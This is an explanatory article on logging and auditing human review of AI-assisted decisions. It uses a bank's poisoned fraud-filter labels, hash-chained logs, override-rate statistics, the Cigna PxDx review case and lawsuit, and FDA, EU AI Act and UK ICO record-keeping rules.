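In June, a customer reports that $4,999 has gone to an account she doesn't recognise. The payment log shows that filter 3.2 gave the payment a score of 3, and staff trace the run number to dataset 12. There they find 120 labelled payments like this one, just under $5,000 and to new accounts. A fraud specialist labels all 120 again without seeing the original labels, and disagrees on 25. Someone using account 57 entered 24 of the 120 original labels, including 20 of the 25 errors. The other 96 labels contain five errors.

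Staff can now work forwards again from account 57, which produced 1,000 labels in dataset 12. The bank marks these labels as withdrawn, without deleting them, and has other annotators relabel the payments without seeing the old labels. It then builds dataset 13, trains filter 3.3, and runs the new filter over every payment that filter 3.2 cleared. Clerks check the payments it flags. At $0.50 a label, replacing the 1,000 labels costs $500. If the bank hadn't recorded who made each label, it might have had to replace all 50,000, for $25,000.

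Bad labels can also spread beyond the dataset they were made for. If the software turns an item into a gold item once three people agree on it, account 57 may have helped set some of the trusted answers. The bank may also have used filter 3.2 to fill in labels for another project. The search has to cover those gold items and labels, as well as any other accounts the same person was using.

Withdrawing a label doesn't undo what a model has learned from it. Until the new filter is ready, the bank could have its software hold every payment of the suspicious kind.

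### Making later edits visible

The investigation would fail if an IT employee who was friends with the annotator had changed "account 57" to "account 31" in the log. A hash chain makes such a change visible. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same hash.

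In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from that entry and the previous entry's hash. In a toy version simple enough to check by hand, each decision is a number made of the case number followed by 1 for "approve" or 2 for "reject". To get each hash, the reader multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new number, and keeps the last two digits. If someone later changes case 41 from "approve" to "reject", its number changes from 411 to 412, and the recalculated hashes for that entry and every later one no longer match the recorded hashes.

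| Case | Original entry | Original hash | Entry after the edit | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 411 | 11 | 412 | 12 |
| 42 | 422 | 99 | 422 | 06 |
| 43 | 431 | 24 | 431 | 73 |

If the culprit changes only the entry, an auditor who recalculates its hash gets 12, but the log shows 11. If the culprit also changes that hash to 12, the hash for case 42 no longer matches. But someone with full access can recalculate every hash from there to the end of the log, and the new chain looks consistent.

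An outside copy of the latest hash prevents this. If an auditor at another company has written down 24, a log that ends in 73 can't be the original. The auditor needs only this short string and never sees the decisions. The toy version has only a hundred possible hashes, so the culprit could find other entries that also lead to 24. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10^77 possible hashes, which is too many to search.

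The outside copy protects only the entries made before it. If the bank sends the auditor a hash once a day and makes 2,000 decisions a day, someone could rewrite up to 2,000 of them before the next copy goes out. Hourly copies would reduce that to about 250 in an eight-hour day. The chain also can't recover the original entries, so the bank needs a backup.

An intact chain doesn't prove that an entry was true when the software saved it, or that anyone reviewed the case carefully. Account 57's false labels go into the chain like all the others. If the account holder has rented the account to someone else, the chain preserves the wrong identity. It also can't reveal a decision that nobody logged.

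### Decision times, override rates and differences between reviewers

The bank's software can calculate several figures from the record every week, and these can help a manager decide whose work to check. None of them is a catch rate, because the record doesn't contain the right answers.

The time a clerk takes to decide on a refund doesn't reliably show how carefully they reviewed it. A clerk who approves one in four seconds may have clicked without looking, spotted an obvious double charge, or opened ten requests in separate tabs and read them all before approving any. A clerk who takes five minutes may be studying the request or away from the desk. Long breaks also distort the average. If 99 decisions take two seconds each and a 20-minute break interrupts another, the average is 14 seconds but the median is still two.

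The override rate is the share of AI suggestions that a reviewer rejects or changes. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer rejects a share *c* of its wrong suggestions and a share *f* of its right ones, the override rate is

*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

With *e* at 2%, *c* at 80% and *f* at 1%, the override rate is about 2.6%. A clerk who rejects 2.6% of suggestions at random has the same rate and catches almost no errors, so a healthy override rate doesn't show that the review is good.

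A very low override rate can be more informative. Reviewers catch errors by overriding them, so *c* can't be larger than the override rate divided by *e*. If a blind audit finds that 2% of the suggestions in a clerk's queue are wrong, and the clerk overrides 0.5%, the clerk catches at most a quarter of the errors. Without the audit, the 0.5% could equally mean that the AI is nearly always right. A sudden rise is ambiguous too, because the AI may have got worse, or the bank may have changed a rule and not yet updated the AI.

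Reviewers who get similar items should make similar decisions. Suppose two clerks each handle 1,000 refunds, and one rejects 1% while the other rejects 3%. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. With only 200 refunds each, the same gap could easily be due to chance. The lenient clerk may be careless or corrupt, but the strict one may be wrong, or may work the night shift, when more fraud arrives. Assigning refunds at random would rule out the difference in shifts. Giving both clerks the same 100 refunds, and having a specialist judge the ones on which they differ, would help show who is right.

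Changes over a shift are also worth watching. If decisions get faster and overrides disappear by late afternoon, approval fatigue is a likely cause, though easier requests may come in later in the day. In all these cases, the bank can learn more by adding requests with known errors to the clerk's queue.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In March 2023, ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation with The Capitol Forum into one of the largest American health insurers. Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks whether the diagnosis on a bill is one for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If it isn't, the claim goes to one of Cigna's doctors to sign the denial. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a ..." According to internal documents, the doctors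 denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but the number of denials independently supports the reporters' account. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, according to a company spreadsheet. If the doctor worked eight hours every weekday and did nothing else, that was 328 hours, or just under ten seconds per claim. This assumes the spreadsheet counts denials, as former Cigna doctors told the reporters. Ten seconds is enough to compare two codes, but not to read a patient's file. Former employees said the doctors didn't see the file at all, which matters more than the speed.

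Cigna (2023) blames "media misrepresentations" and presents PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster. It says PxDx applies to only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically, and patients have already been treated by then. A doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* adds that, according to the company, a physician individually reviews unmatched claims, no more than 50 at a time. Cigna also says the system only matches codes and involves no algorithm or artificial intelligence. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admits using it to determine whether some services are medically necessary.

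The 94% describes the automatic part of the system and is little evidence of how doctors reviewed the rest. Cigna's better argument is that these claims didn't need much review. Cigna says in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document in which both sides set out their case, that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. If that is all a review requires, a few seconds might be enough. But the software has already compared the codes, so a doctor who sees little else has little basis for correcting it.

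One of the denied claims was for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. The patient, himself a doctor, appealed. Another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, but an independent reviewer read the file and found that the test had been justified. A single case can't show how often the denials were wrong, and neither can appeals in general, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. The published figures also omit the most useful number, how often a doctor refused to sign a denial the software had proposed.

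The lawsuit is a proposed class action in a federal court in California. The patients say Cigna denied claims in batches without the individual review by a doctor that it had promised. In March 2025, the court dismissed their claim for benefits under their health plans and removed three of the six named plaintiffs. It let two other claims continue, one that Cigna breached its duty to plan members under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, and one that it broke California's unfair competition law. The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) removed another plaintiff in August 2026, leaving two.

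By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent a class of 3 million people. Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose this under the timetable both sides proposed in August. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. The two sides therefore still dispute how long the doctors spent and whether it was enough.

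### What the rules require

Drug companies have had to keep audit trails for much longer than AI developers. A company that could quietly overwrite a failed laboratory test might sell a bad batch of medicine. Since 1997, the US Food and Drug Administration's rules on electronic records (21 CFR Part 11) have required computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of every entry, change and deletion. A change must not hide the earlier information, and the company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record. The European Union's 2011 guidelines for computer systems in drug manufacturing (Annex 11) add that companies should document the reason for a change and review their audit trails regularly.

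These rules are a good model for correcting labels and for changing guidelines or gold items. They help less with hurried approvals, because a clerk who approves forty refunds in a minute and never changes them still leaves an audit trail that complies with the rules.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems, such as the bank's loan system, be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and monitor its operation in use.

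Article 12 doesn't list the clerk's reason, the time taken or the guideline version. Its only detailed list is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. That list, as reproduced by the data protection consultancy DATUREX, includes the identity of the people who verified a match. The bank could argue that its loan system's log needn't name the clerk, although it would be hard to monitor how people use the system without knowing what they decided.

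Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks must keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, a guide from a software project, lists a ten-year retention period for the logs of high-risk systems, but the Act sets that period for technical documentation. This documentation must describe how the developer labelled its data, which is different from recording who made each label.

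None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards and national authorities that companies need were late. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

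British guidance is more specific about the reviewer. *Human review*, part of a toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asks organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, and why. It also asks them to log review decisions and what the reviewer considered. An organisation needs both logs, because a list of overrides alone doesn't show how many AI decisions the reviewer accepted.

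The ICO also expects organisations to be able to re-review or overturn past decisions, for example because of a single rogue reviewer. Reviewers should have a manageable caseload and enough authority to challenge the system. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" as an option. Much like seeded errors, this uses deliberately misleading information to test whether reviewers' input is meaningful. These are expectations rather than separate legal duties, but they help protect the legal rights people have when a machine alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. An organisation could otherwise evade those rights by having someone click "approve".

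### Unread logs, padded times and privacy

A log can't prevent errors if nobody reads it. Nobody at the bank could read 2,000 records a day, but a manager could look at the weekly figures and then go through 50 random records and 50 unusual ones. At three minutes each, that takes five hours. What the manager looks for also matters. ProPublica reports that Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. So the company was reading its records regularly, but it used the figures that alarmed outsiders as an ordinary measure of productivity. Even an unread log can help after something has gone wrong, as it did in tracing account 57.

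Reviewers may also change their behaviour once they know what managers look at. If the bank flags every decision made in under ten seconds, a clerk can wait twelve seconds without reading the case and then approve it, which improves the log without catching more errors. The bank may be able to spot this by comparing review times with case length, because a careful reader takes longer over a three-page letter than a two-line request, while a clerk who is only waiting doesn't. But clerks could learn to imitate that too. It is safer to set no minimum time and to judge clerks on seeded errors that they can't distinguish from real ones.

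A minimum override rate would be worse, because it would push clerks to reject honest customers' refunds. Suppose a clerk rejects 150 of 10,000 refunds, and a manager demands 300. If 1% of the remaining refunds are fraudulent and the clerk picks another 150 at random, one or two will be fraudulent and the rest will be legitimate. At the costs assumed earlier, the bank would save about $600 in fraud and spend nearly $1,500 on complaints and staff time. The clerk would also appear, from the record, to be judging refunds independently of the AI.

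The record can also make it easy to blame a clerk unfairly for approving a fraud, even if a colleague was off sick and the clerk had only 36 seconds for each refund. Recording the queue length at each decision would show how much of the fault lay with whoever set the staffing.

An audit trail doesn't need much of what a vendor could record about its annotators. The complaints against Scale AI concern keystrokes and mouse movements, whereas the record for payment 20418 contains two timestamps and a list of opened documents. The bank can replace reviewers' names with account numbers and keep the list matching names to numbers in a separate file that only investigators can open.

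Privacy law may also require the bank to delete someone's details, but deleting an entry breaks a hash chain. The bank can avoid this by keeping personal details outside the chain and storing in it only a hash of those details combined with a long random number. When the bank deletes the details and the random number, the chain stays intact, and nobody can work out the name by testing likely names against the hash.

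The bank can then keep different parts of the record for different lengths of time. It could delete decision times after a few months, once any dispute about them is over, unless the law requires it to keep them. But it needs to know which account made each label for as long as it uses a model trained on that label.
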